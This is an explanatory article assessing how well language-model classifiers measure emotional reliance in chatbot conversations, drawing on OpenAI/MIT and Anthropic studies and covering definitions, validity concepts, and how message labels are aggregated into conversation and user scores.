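# The validity of automated classifiers that detect emotional reliance in chat logs

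## What these classifiers do and what it means for one to be valid

Emotional reliance on a chatbot means leaning on it for comfort, company or validation so much that it may displace other people or harm the user, though definitions differ between studies. AI developers and academic researchers estimate how common it is by having language models read chatbot conversations and label them for signs of loneliness, attachment or dependence. They then publish the share of conversations that received each label. Each label comes from a language model's answer to a written question about a piece of text, so the published figures are useful only if those answers track what the question is meant to measure.

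*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) includes a short example of the text these classifiers label. A user greets ChatGPT and then writes, "You're my best friend, did you know that?" The chatbot replies, "Neat!" One of the paper's classifiers checks whether a user's message contains affectionate or appreciative language towards the chatbot, and its list of indicators includes "You're a great friend." The paper doesn't give a label for this exchange, but under that definition it has to be yes. That label correctly describes the sentence but tells us very little about the user, who may be lonely and mean every word, or may be bored and curious to see how the chatbot responds.

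### How a prompted classifier works

These classifiers consist of a prompt and a general-purpose language model. The prompt contains a description of the task, one question, some exclusions (for example, a story the user wants help writing does not count) and the conversation, with the message to be classified marked. The model returns yes, no or unsure. Researchers had to train older text classifiers on large sets of labelled examples, but they can make a new classifier of this kind by writing a question and change what it measures by editing a sentence.

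Some classifiers process a whole conversation at once, and some return a grade. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) use a small model to discard conversations unrelated to their subject, such as purely technical ones, and then a larger model to grade the rest from none to severe on each attribute.

Developers use automated classifiers partly because there are too many conversations for people to read. Phang and colleagues ran roughly 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations. A person reading one conversation a minute would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, to read them all.

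The other reason is privacy. People tell chatbots things they would not want a company employee to read. OpenAI therefore ran its classifiers on platform conversations without human readers. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the process returned only the labels and kept none of the text. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio, which groups and summarises conversations so that its staff see patterns rather than individual chats.

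When the classifier labels a conversation in the main sample "yes", nobody can read the conversation to check the label. The classifier has to be checked on other conversations: examples the company keeps for testing, public collections, chats that users chose to share, or chats by trial participants who gave consent. Anthropic acknowledges that users who send feedback may not be representative of its users in general. A classifier could do well on their conversations and worse on those used to calculate the published rate.

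### The two main bodies of work

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a joint study in two parts. In the first, OpenAI applied EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 classifiers, to the conversations of heavy users and randomly chosen users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's speech interface. The classifiers look for affective cues, which are local signs that emotion is shaping an exchange. OpenAI also followed about 6,000 of the heavy users over three months and collected 4,076 responses to a short survey. The second part was a randomised trial that 981 people completed. They used either a text version of ChatGPT or one of two voice versions for 28 days, and filled in questionnaires on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. The trial also produced 31,857 conversations, so the team could compare the classifiers' labels with the same people's questionnaire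 scores. The team ran a larger set of 53 classifiers, EmoClassifiersV2, only on the trial data, and OpenAI released the prompts for both sets. Most users' conversations contained few affective cues, and a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share. Phang and colleagues describe the labels as descriptive statistics about patterns of conversation and do not claim that they are precise about individual interactions.

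Anthropic has studied conversations with its own chatbot, Claude. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) began with about 4.5 million conversations from thirteen days in April 2025 and classed 2.9 per cent of them as affective, meaning personal exchanges with an emotional or psychological motive, such as coaching, counselling or companionship. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 per cent. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues followed with a study of disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs become less accurate or their judgments and actions drift away from their own values. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 and treated attachment and reliance as "amplifying factors", conditions that may make disempowerment more likely. In its plain-language account of the paper, Anthropic reports severe attachment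 in about 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe reliance or dependency in about 1 in 2,500.

### Cues, states and harms

Readers could take the figure of 1 in 2,500 to mean that certain phrases appear in that share of conversations, that the people who wrote them depend on the chatbot, or that the chatbot is harming them. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

A claim about cues, such as the claim that a message contains affectionate language, concerns only the text. Other readers can check it by applying the same written definition to the same message. If they cannot agree, the definition may be flawed.

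A claim about a state is a claim about the user, for example that they are lonely, attached to the chatbot, or unable to manage a day without it. The transcript is only indirect evidence for such a claim, so checking it requires another source, such as a questionnaire or an interview. The OpenAI and MIT study uses the word "loneliness" for both kinds of claim. It is the name of a classifier that looks for language that suggests isolation, and also of trial participants' score on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire. The classifier and the score can disagree, since a lonely person may spend a month asking about spreadsheets and a contented one may write at length about a bad weekend.

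The sentiment prompt in Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) instructs the model to score "I feel such peace thinking about death" as positive, because only the expressed tone counts. This rule is defensible for coding language, but it would be a terrible way to judge how the writer is doing. Anthropic states that its analysis captures expressed language, not validated psychological states. The scheme that Sharma and colleagues use is less cautious in its wording, describing the severe grade of reliance as "User cannot function without AI". That is a statement about someone's life, but the model assigns it based on one conversation.

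A claim about harm also needs a comparison. Saying that a chatbot is harming someone means that the person would be better off using it less, differently, or not at all, and no transcript records how that alternative would have gone. Sharma and colleagues handle this problem by measuring what they call disempowerment *potential*. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. Every consultation has the potential for disempowerment, and whether it becomes actual depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their own best interest.

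Users sometimes report harm themselves, for example by saying they regret sending a message that the chatbot drafted. From such reports, and from signs that users had acted on false beliefs, Sharma and colleagues estimate that 0.048 per cent of conversations show actualised distortion of beliefs and 0.018 per cent show actualised distortion of actions. They consider these figures likely lower bounds, because users who regret following the advice may never return to say so. That is a reasonable inference about missed cases, but it depends on the flagged cases being real. At rates this low, one false alarm in every few thousand conversations would be enough to make the estimates too high.

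A randomised trial is the usual way to supply the missing comparison. The OpenAI and MIT trial compared versions of ChatGPT and kinds of daily task, but it had no group that went without a chatbot, an omission that Phang and colleagues list among the things they would change. After four weeks, participants were on average less lonely but also socialised less with other people. Without a chatbot-free group, the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

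### Constructs and the kinds of validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies measurement methods from the social sciences to computational systems. It uses the word *construct* for an attribute, such as socioeconomic status, that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. In chat logs, loneliness is a construct that researchers might infer from sentences such as "nobody has called me this week."

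One of their examples shows how the inference can fail. Software in American healthcare selected patients for extra support by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that costs reflect need. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs because they had different access to care. In the one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18 per cent of the selected patients were Black. Inferring loneliness from chat logs risks the same mistake, because the logs reveal loneliness only when people are willing to type about it.

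Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt this way of thinking to systems such as chatbots. They distinguish between the broad idea, the explicit definition that someone settles on, the instrument, and the numbers it produces. For a chat-log study, the broad idea would be emotional reliance in the everyday sense, and the instrument would be the prompt, the model that processes it and the rule for adding up the labels. They complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the broad idea to the instrument, which makes it hard to know what they have measured. Prompted classifiers make it very easy to skip the definition, since a researcher can put the word "dependence" into a question and get answers back without defining it.

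*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) attributes vague measurement targets to the open-ended design of these systems, which people can use for almost anything. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that judge text, which is also what an emotional-reliance classifier does.

In this tradition, validity is the extent to which measurements mean what their users take them to mean. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree and needs several kinds of support. *Content validity* is the extent to which an instrument covers all the relevant parts of the construct and nothing else. For example, a dependence classifier that detects only statements about missing the chatbot would overlook a user who consults it before every conversation with a spouse.

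Most other checks compare the classifier's labels with an outside measure, called a *criterion*, such as a human reader's label for the same message or the user's score on a questionnaire. *Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same construct. For example, users whose chats often trigger a loneliness classifier should also tend to score high on a loneliness questionnaire. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. Two language models that answer the same badly worded question may agree because they misread the same messages.

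A classifier has *discriminant validity* if its labels don't agree strongly with measures of different constructs. A loneliness classifier that flags every sad conversation, including one from a grieving person surrounded by family, is measuring sadness. Some overlap is legitimate because lonely people are often sad, but the labels should overlap only as much as the constructs do.

Wallach and colleagues also count the consequences of measuring as part of validity, an idea they credit to Samuel Messick, who proposed it in 1987. Suppose a company adjusts its chatbot until the attachment rate falls. The chatbot might now steer users away from the phrases that trigger the classifier, while users rely on the chatbot as much as before. In that case, using the measure would have made it less valid.

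Wallach and colleagues argue that when developers test a classifier on conversations that people have labelled, they check only one narrow kind of validity. People who label conversations for emotional reliance see only the transcript, so their agreement with the classifier is evidence that it detects cues in the text but shows little about the user's state.

### The vocabulary of error

Once researchers have chosen a criterion, they can count a classifier's mistakes against it. They use four terms, which the table illustrates with invented and unrelated numbers.

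| Term | Meaning | Example from chat logs |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The true share of cases that have the attribute | 20 in every 1,000 conversations involve emotional reliance |
| Sensitivity | The share of true cases that the classifier flags | Of 50 conversations that involve reliance, it flags 40 |
| Specificity | The share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged | Of 1,000 conversations without reliance, it leaves 950 alone |
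| Positive predictive value | The share of flagged cases that are true cases | Of 100 flagged conversations, 30 involve reliance |

A reader of a flagged conversation wants to know the positive predictive value, which falls as the attribute becomes rarer, even if the classifier stays the same. All four figures also depend on the criterion. The classifier's yes to the message about the best friend is a correct detection if the criterion is a human reader's judgment that the language is affectionate, but a false alarm if the criterion is a questionnaire on which the same user shows no sign of attachment. Readers can therefore learn little from a claim that a classifier is "90 per cent accurate" unless they know the criterion.

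A larger sample of chats, even one of millions, narrows the error bars around a rate but does not correct a classifier's consistent errors. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with height. Repeated readings from an unbiased ruler average out to a person's true height, but people on dating websites overstate theirs, men more than women, and collecting more profiles does not correct that. Sharma and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 0.045 to 0.052 per cent for actualised distortion of beliefs. This interval accounts for chance in which conversations were sampled, but not for wrong labels.

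## What the classifiers are told to look for

Consistent errors often begin with the wording of a prompt. If a question about dependence also covers annoyance at a slow website, a model that follows it faithfully will count annoyed people as dependent. Human readers who follow the same question will do the same, so comparing their answers with the model's will not reveal the mistake. Finding such errors requires reading the definitions, and the ones OpenAI and Anthropic use differ more than their names suggest.

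### Three sets of definitions

Phang and colleagues wrote the questions for EmoClassifiersV1, the set of classifiers that OpenAI ran on its users' conversations. They first reviewed earlier research and material such as the results of red teaming, in which testers tried to provoke bad behaviour from GPT-4o. The set has two levels, one of which consists of five broad classifiers that label whole conversations for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence. Their definitions are loose. For example, vulnerability means openness about struggles or sensitive emotions, and a conversation counts as potentially dependent if there are hints that the user depends on the chatbot "for emotional validation or support".

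Twenty narrower classifiers then look for specific cues, but only where a related broad classifier has returned a positive result. Twelve examine the user's messages, six examine the chatbot's, and two examine exchanges between the two. The Pet Name classifier, for example, checks whether the chatbot called the user something like "honey" or "sweetie". A high rate mainly reflects ChatGPT's behavior, though some users may have asked for the endearments. In the trial with MIT, the voice version with an engaging personality triggered the classifiers for chatbot messages more often than the neutral voice version did, but the classifiers for user messages did not show the same pattern. Adding all the cues together to estimate users' reliance would therefore partly measure the chatbot's personality.

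OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes emotional reliance more narrowly. It introduces a "taxonomy", a detailed guide to what such conversations look like and how the chatbot should respond. The announcement summarises the guide in one sentence, which separates healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". This wording is looser, since heightened attachment need not be exclusive or harm the user. Because the announcement doesn't include the full guide, readers can't tell which description the figure fits.

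OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, also uses the term "emotional reliance", but for a test of whether ChatGPT's replies in deliberately difficult cases follow the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence. The score rose from 0.507 for the August version of the default model to 0.976 for the October version. The test does not measure how many people rely on ChatGPT.

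Sharma and colleagues split emotional reliance into two parts and wrote a grading guide, or schema, for each. *Reliance and dependency* covers users who need the chatbot to get through daily life and suffer distress or dysfunction without it. *Attachment* covers users whose sense of self or worth becomes enmeshed with the chatbot as a friend, companion or partner. A separate factor, authority projection, covers users who defer to the chatbot as an expert or a master. Each schema illustrates its four grades with invented users.

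| Definition | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EmoClassifiersV1, potential dependence | Hints of dependence on the chatbot for validation or support | Stories and images that the user wants help making |
| EmoClassifiersV1, narrower cues | Thanks, affection, trust, shared problems, preference for the chatbot, pet names from the chatbot | The same stories and images |
| OpenAI, emotional reliance | Exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations | "Healthy engagement" |
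| Sharma and colleagues, reliance and dependency | Distress or dysfunction without the chatbot, loss of other support | Heavy use, gratitude, affection, role-play |
| Sharma and colleagues, attachment | Self-worth or identity tied to the chatbot, romantic love for it | Gratitude, painful disclosures, deference to an expert |

These definitions would classify the user who called ChatGPT their best friend differently. Under EmoClassifiersV1, the message probably counts as both "alleviating loneliness" and affectionate language, because the loneliness classifier lists referring to the chatbot as a friend as an indicator. The reliance schema from Sharma and colleagues excludes calling the chatbot "friend", and their attachment schema grades friendship language as mild, two steps below the severe cases in Anthropic's headline figure. The message wouldn't count under OpenAI's October definition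 either, since nothing in it suggests that the user is giving anything up for ChatGPT. The two companies' rates measure different behaviour, so they aren't directly comparable.

### Questions that catch too much

Several of the EmoClassifiersV1 questions cover much more than emotional reliance. The Affectionate Language question also counts appreciation, and one of its two examples is "Thank you for being here". Many people thank a chatbot out of habit, and a model could reasonably answer yes to "thanks, that worked".

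The Distress from Unavailability question is about dependency, with distress at the chatbot's absence as its example, but its indicators also include frustration when the chatbot is "otherwise failing to serve the user's purpose". A programmer who swears at ChatGPT for breaking the same function three times fits that description. This is frustration with a tool that works badly, rather than the distress a dependent user would feel at losing access to it. The broad classifiers should screen out many such conversations before this question comes up, but they may let one through if the programmer also mentions having a terrible week.

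The full Fear of Addiction question is "Does the user express a fear of addiction?" It doesn't mention the chatbot, so read literally it also covers someone who is worried about their drinking. The screening won't exclude many of these cases, because a person who confides that worry is also likely to trigger the vulnerability classifier. Sharing Problems covers "personal problems or experiences", so a happy account of a holiday might qualify.

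Phang and colleagues add worked examples to some of the questions, but a few appear to conflict with the rules they illustrate. Expression of Desire checks whether the chatbot expresses a wish for some outcome beyond satisfying the user. Yet "I want to help you with your problem" is listed as a positive example, and chatbots often write sentences like that. The question about personal information excludes anything that is part of a task. But in one of its positive examples, the chatbot asks the user to describe an influential person and promises feedback on the answer, which looks very much like practice for a language exam. In such cases, one model may follow the rule while another follows the example.

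Some of the classifiers' questions overlap. "You're a great friend" is given as an example of affectionate language, and calling the chatbot a friend is listed as a sign of alleviating loneliness. The two rates will therefore tend to rise together even if affection and loneliness are unrelated among the users, and part of any correlation between them will come from the wording of the prompts.

EmoClassifiersV2 adds clarifying criteria to every question and offers optional rewordings, so researchers can check whether a label stays the same when the question is phrased differently. This should catch some accidental misreadings, but it won't correct a definition that is too broad, since each rewording uses the same definition.

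Sharma and colleagues guard against most of these mistakes by instructing the model not to treat politeness, enthusiasm, heavy use or deep disclosure as automatic signs of a problem. A user who says once that the chatbot sees them "in a way nobody else does" gets a grade of "none" for attachment, because a higher grade requires a pattern of such remarks.

Their schemas have other weaknesses. The guidance on wording lists "I'm addicted" as suggesting severe reliance, although people also say this casually about hobbies such as crosswords. The severe grade is for users who cannot function without the chatbot, but one of its examples is a depressed user who felt panicked during an outage and whose "basic functioning is maintained". A model that follows this example will give the severe grade to people who don't meet its definition.

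The reliance schema illustrates its lowest grade, "none", with four users: someone preparing for a performance review, someone who has recovered from a car accident, someone with well-managed diabetes and a contented introvert. The vulnerability schema also uses these four as examples of "none". All of them are doing fine, but none of the descriptions is about how the person would cope without a chatbot. A model that relies on these examples could grade reliance partly by how troubled the user seems, which would weaken the classifier's discriminant validity.

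### What the questionnaires cover

The questionnaires in the OpenAI and MIT trial cover attributes similar to those the broad classifiers target. The ULS-8, a short version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, measures loneliness as a feeling of social isolation. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale covers signs of addiction to ChatGPT: preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control, and use of the chatbot to change one's mood.

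The third questionnaire, the Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9), is about dependence on a partner. Phang and colleagues summarise its criteria under three headings. The addictive criteria include intense longing for the partner and emotional subordination to them. The bonding criteria include an unhealthy style of relating and a loss of autonomy. The cognitive-affective criteria include self-deception and negative feelings. Using the scale for ChatGPT assumes that the answers mean the same thing when a chatbot takes the partner's place. But it isn't obvious what emotional subordination to a chatbot would be, since subordination to a partner means giving way to another person's wishes.

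The classifiers can only echo the parts of these questionnaires that leave a trace in conversation.

| Questionnaire | Attribute | Could it show in a chat? |
|---|---|---|
| ULS-8 | Feeling isolated | Yes, if the user mentions it |
| ADS-9 | Longing | Yes, users can express it to the chatbot directly |
| ADS-9 | Loss of autonomy | Sometimes, through repeated requests for decisions |
| ADS-9 | Self-deception | Hardly ever, since the user would have to see through it |
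| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Mood modification | Sometimes, if the user writes that talking helps |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Preoccupation | Only if the user describes thinking about the chatbot at other times |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Loss of control | Rarely, because failed attempts to stop happen across many days |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Withdrawal symptoms | Rarely, because they occur while the user is away |

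Longing and a declared preference for the chatbot are the easiest to detect. The example for the Prefer Chatbot classifier is "It's easier to talk to you than to my friends." In its survey of ChatGPT users, OpenAI asked whether they agreed with almost the same statement, that talking to ChatGPT was more comfortable for them than face-to-face interaction.

Withdrawal is much harder to detect in chat logs. People can't write to a chatbot that is down, so they can only mention their distress after access returns, and most would probably carry on with what they were doing instead. The survey could ask people whether they would be upset to lose access for a while, but a classifier can only detect that distress if a user brings it up.

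Loss of control may leave no trace in the chat log. A person who opens ChatGPT at three in the morning, having promised themselves not to, can send the same message as a nurse on a night shift. Neglect of friends, which is central to OpenAI's October definition, also happens outside the conversation. A user who has stopped answering invitations might tell the chatbot only that nobody calls any more, and a classifier would detect the loneliness but not the neglect that led to it.

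Sharma and colleagues build their reliance schema around the right question, "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" They also instruct the model to go by what the user says and does in the transcript, without inferring a mental state. This reduces wild guesses, but a dependent user who never discusses being without the chatbot will usually be graded "none", however many hours they spend on it.

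Some example users in the schema also have histories that no single conversation would contain. One example of moderate reliance is a user who discusses a relationship over 15 to 20 conversations in three months, but the classifier receives only one transcript. In the attachment schema, Sharma and colleagues address this limit by telling the model to infer patterns from remarks such as "I keep coming back". Most of the reliance the classifier can detect is therefore reliance that users have noticed in themselves and described.

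The choice of factors reinforces this bias. Sharma and colleagues picked their four amplifying factors partly because a model could identify them from single transcripts. This is sensible given the available data, but it means that a factor must be visible in the text to count. Users who don't express their reliance lower the measured rate, while loose phrases such as "I'm addicted" raise it. We can't tell from the definitions alone which effect is larger.

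### Fiction and role-play

The EmoClassifiersV1 template includes an instruction for the model to ignore the story when a user wants help writing fiction, because a novelist who asks ChatGPT to write a lonely widow's diary may not be lonely. The model is also told to ignore descriptions of images the user wants to generate. The fiction instruction works when the story is separate from the rest of the conversation, such as when someone pastes in a chapter and asks for edits.

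In role-play, the story is told through the conversation itself, so a user who writes "I missed you all day, darling" may be speaking as a character, sincerely, or a bit of both. The template's rule refers to help with writing, and it's unclear whether a model should apply it to role-play. Relationship Title, one of the two classifiers for exchanges, checks whether the conversation involves accepting or asking for a title such as boyfriend or wife. Almost any role-played romance would meet that criterion.

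Sharma and colleagues list role-play and fiction as not counting as reliance, but their attachment schema does not exclude them. Its severe grade covers declarations of love and elaborate personas that a user maintains across sessions. One example is a user who has saved the chatbot's personality profile and a shared backstory, and who couldn't stop crying when the session reset. Apart from the crying, this example could also describe a keen player of a long-running game.

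Companionship and role-play made up less than 0.5 per cent of conversations in Anthropic's earlier study, and Anthropic's rate for severe attachment is about 0.08 per cent. The two figures come from different samples, but if role-play makes up anywhere near 0.5 per cent of conversations, misreading a modest share of it as sincere would account for a large part of the 0.08 per cent.

Leaving out all role-play would create the opposite error, missing people who know that a character is invented but still spend too much time with it. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports on a study by Karen Shen, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, and co-workers. They examined 334 Reddit posts by people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots or feared that they might be. According to Neuroscience News, the three main patterns in those posts were role-playing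 and fantasy worlds, emotional attachment, and endless information-seeking.

A better exclusion might ignore what users say in character but keep what they say out of character, such as "I should have been asleep hours ago". It would still miss users who never break character.

### Attachment, addiction or neither

Researchers also disagree about what the classifiers should look for. Yan (2026) reviewed 51 publications in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* and concluded that trust, reliance, attachment, companionship, problematic use and dependence are labels for different processes. Yan rated 16 of the 22 empirical studies as lower-leverage evidence and the other six as moderate. Yan did all the selection and coding alone and did not keep complete search records, so another reviewer might have sorted the studies differently. However,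 *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a scoping review of problematic AI use, also contains an example of these concepts being combined. It describes a study that defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment combined with difficulty in stopping, so a classifier that detects attachment would measure only one of the two parts of that definition.

Those who describe emotional reliance as attachment draw on attachment theory. According to *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, the theory holds that people have an innate tendency to seek out a figure who can serve as a secure base and as a safe haven when they are distressed. A classifier based on this theory should look for users who turn to the chatbot in particular when they are upset, and who are shaken when they lose it. The attachment schema from Sharma and colleagues includes some of these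 signs, but its severe grade depends mainly on identity and self-worth. The second half of the schema's full title, "Attachment and Co-Dependency", therefore describes the severe cases better.

In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) argue for treating heavy involvement with chatbots as a possible behavioural addiction that could interact with a person's vulnerability to psychosis. Their article is a viewpoint that mainly proposes a framework rather than testing one. The Reddit study by Shen and co-workers provides more direct evidence, comparing posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. Neuroscience News reports that some users could not stop thinking about the chatbot, became distressed when they tried to give it up, and saw their jobs, studies or relationships suffer.

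These accounts are hard to dismiss as ordinary enthusiasm. But the researchers started with people who already suspected they were addicted, so the posts can't show how common the problem is, and a Reddit post is no substitute for a clinical assessment. Critics of the addiction label object that there is too little evidence of impaired functioning among users. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* similarly concludes that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companion AI as a clinical disorder, though better evidence might. Some users can be in real trouble before researchers have shown that they have a distinct disorder, so the two sides disagree more about what to call the users' condition than about the users themselves.

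Classifiers also risk treating ordinary fondness as a mild form of emotional dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* distinguishes familiarity and affection, which can make someone want to return to a conversation, from emotional dependence, which concerns how strongly they rely on it to manage distress and whether they keep control over their use. Two people can spend the same amount of time with a chatbot, one for casual enjoyment and the other because it has become central to how they cope. A count of affectionate messages might not distinguish them either.

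The right name for a classifier depends on which position is correct. If addiction is the right construct, calling the classifier "addiction" or "problematic use" requires evidence of conflict and relapse over weeks, and a label from one conversation can support only something like "user reports losing control". If attachment is the right construct, the name requires evidence of a lasting bond, and a single affectionate message is far from enough. If neither has been shown, the safest name is one that describes the text of the chat.

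Hedged names such as "potentially dependent" are hard to prove wrong, because almost anyone who talks to a chatbot about their feelings could be described that way. Prefer Chatbot is a better name because a reader can check whether the user wrote that they would rather discuss their feelings with the chatbot than with people.

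## How labels on messages become scores for conversations and users

Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT, in the middle of a long chat about her garden, that it is easier to talk to than her friends. The Prefer Chatbot classifier should flag that message. But the published rates are mostly for conversations and users, so researchers need a rule for how one flagged message counts toward the scores for the whole chat and for the woman. Changing that rule can change a rate severalfold even if every label stays the same.

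### The EmoClassifiersV1 pipeline

Phang and colleagues run EmoClassifiersV1 in five steps:

1. A language classifier removes conversations that aren't in English, which also limits whose conversations the study covers.
2. The five broad, or top-level, classifiers label the conversation.
3. Each of the narrower classifiers, or sub-classifiers, runs only if at least one top-level classifier linked to it has returned a yes. Otherwise the pipeline records a no.
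4. A sub-classifier that runs labels every message or exchange of the relevant kind, with the earlier messages as context. A single yes makes the whole conversation positive.
5. A user's score on a classifier is the share of their conversations that are positive.

The fourth step describes the trial. For the platform analysis, OpenAI used a variant in which the model judged the whole conversation in one query. The two halves of the study therefore use different procedures to produce rates with the same names. A model judging eighty messages together may overlook one affectionate sentence that it would catch in a message judged alone, but it has only one chance to raise a false alarm instead of eighty. Running both versions on the same conversations would show how much this matters, but Phang and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

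The fifth step scores each user by the percentage of their conversations that are positive, regardless of how many they have. A person with one positive conversation out of two scores 50 per cent, as does a person with 200 out of 400. Someone who has ten intimate conversations among a thousand, with the rest about work, scores 1 per cent. By this measure, most of the heavy users in the platform analysis triggered most classifiers rarely or never, while a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues ranked the users separately for each classifier, so the users who rank highest for loneliness may not rank highest for pet names.

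### What the first stage filters out

Skipping the sub-classifiers for conversations with little emotional content saves a lot of computation. It also prevents some false alarms, because the sub-classifiers can't wrongly flag messages in those conversations. But if the top-level classifiers miss a conversation, the sub-classifiers can't catch it later.

Suppose the top-level stage catches 80 per cent of the conversations that contain a certain cue, and the sub-classifier catches 80 per cent of those that reach it. If the two stages err independently, the pipeline finds 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the true cases. It misses more than a third, although either stage would seem adequate when tested alone.

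The real figure could be higher. Both stages will probably catch a conversation full of obvious distress, so their successes overlap. A sub-classifier linked to two top-level classifiers also has two chances to run. If each top-level classifier independently catches 80 per cent of cases, together they will catch 96 per cent, and the whole pipeline will find about 77 per cent.

But the pipeline is more likely to miss remarks that people make in passing during practical conversations than cues in conversations that already look emotional. The gardener's remark is one sentence in a chat about compost, so the top-level classifiers could reasonably return a no for the whole conversation, and Prefer Chatbot would then never run.

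The first stage also makes the two levels of classifiers agree to some extent, because a conversation can be positive for a sub-classifier only if it is positive for a top-level one. In OpenAI's survey, users who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger classifiers at both levels more often, but the results from the two levels are not independent evidence. EmoClassifiersV2 has no first-stage filter, which is one reason the team ran it only on the much smaller set of trial conversations.

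### Long conversations and the any-message rule

Under the fourth step, each message is another chance for a conversation to be labeled positive. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes false positives more likely in long conversations.

Let *p* be the chance that the classifier wrongly flags a message without the cue. The chance that it gets all *n* such messages right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent per message, a conversation of 10 such messages has a 4.9 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, and a conversation of 100 has a 39 per cent chance.

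This calculation assumes that the conversation has passed the first stage and that the errors are independent. The errors probably cluster, because a model that misclassifies a running joke once is likely to do so again. Clustering would lower the 39 per cent figure, but long conversations would still produce more false alarms than short ones.

Phang and colleagues propose a correction that makes long conversations comparable to conversations of a standard length, *K*. If the classifier has labelled *N* messages in a conversation and *m* of them are positive, they calculate how often a random draw of *K* messages would include a positive one, rather than checking whether any of the *N* is positive.

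There are C(*N*, *K*) ways to draw *K* messages from *N*. Of these, C(*N* − *m*, *K*) avoid every positive message. The share of draws with at least one positive message is therefore:

adjusted score = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

Conversations shorter than *K* keep their original score of 1 or 0. For a conversation of 100 messages with one positive, and *K* = 10, the fraction of draws that miss the positive message is C(99, 10) / C(100, 10) = 0.90, so the adjusted score is 0.10. This is the chance that a random draw of ten messages from the hundred includes the positive one. Without the correction, the conversation would score 1.

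In the example with the 0.5 per cent error rate, the correction lowers the average score of the 100-message conversations from 39 per cent to 4.9 per cent, the same as for 10-message conversations. This makes the two comparable, but both still contain false alarms. The correction also can't distinguish a false alarm from a real cue. If someone writes "I can't cope without you" once in a hundred messages and means it, that conversation's score also drops to 0.10.

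Phang and colleagues tried the correction on the trial participants, whom they had divided into ten groups by total time spent with ChatGPT. The overall pattern stayed similar, but the heaviest users scored relatively lower than before. Heavy users also tend to have longer conversations, so part of their apparent emotional engagement was an effect of length, though the paper does not quantify it. The paper's other results use the uncorrected scores, which are simpler to interpret.

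The correction needs a separate label for each message, so it can't be applied to the platform analysis, where the model gave one answer per conversation. It would have been useful there because OpenAI selected heavy users by counting messages, requiring each to be among the top 1,000 senders of Advanced Voice Mode messages on at least one day. If these users also have longer conversations, some of the gap between them and randomly chosen users may come from length. The formula for false alarms doesn't apply to a single query, but a longer transcript still contains more material that could lead the model to answer yes.

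### Counting messages or counting conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the full report on the OpenAI and MIT trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues used the same classifiers on the same trial as Phang and colleagues, but they calculated the share of each participant's messages that were positive, whereas Phang and colleagues calculated the share of conversations. The table shows how much this difference can matter for four invented users. Each sent 100 messages, and those with ten conversations sent ten in each.

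| User's messages | Share of messages | Share of conversations | Share of conversations, corrected with *K* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation, one positive message | 1% | 100% | 10% |
| Ten conversations, one positive message in total | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Ten conversations, ten positive messages, all in one of them | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ten conversations, one positive message in each | 10% | 100% | 100% |

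The users in the top two rows may have written the same things, but their uncorrected shares of conversations are 100 and 10 per cent because one kept a single chat open and the other started new ones. Counting messages instead of conversations avoids this problem, as does the correction.

Counting messages also has a weakness. In the bottom two rows, a user who had a single bad evening has the same share of messages as a user who returned to the same subject every time. Since emotional reliance involves coming back repeatedly, the corrected share of conversations seems the better score for it. The share of messages is better for measuring how emotional someone's chats are overall.

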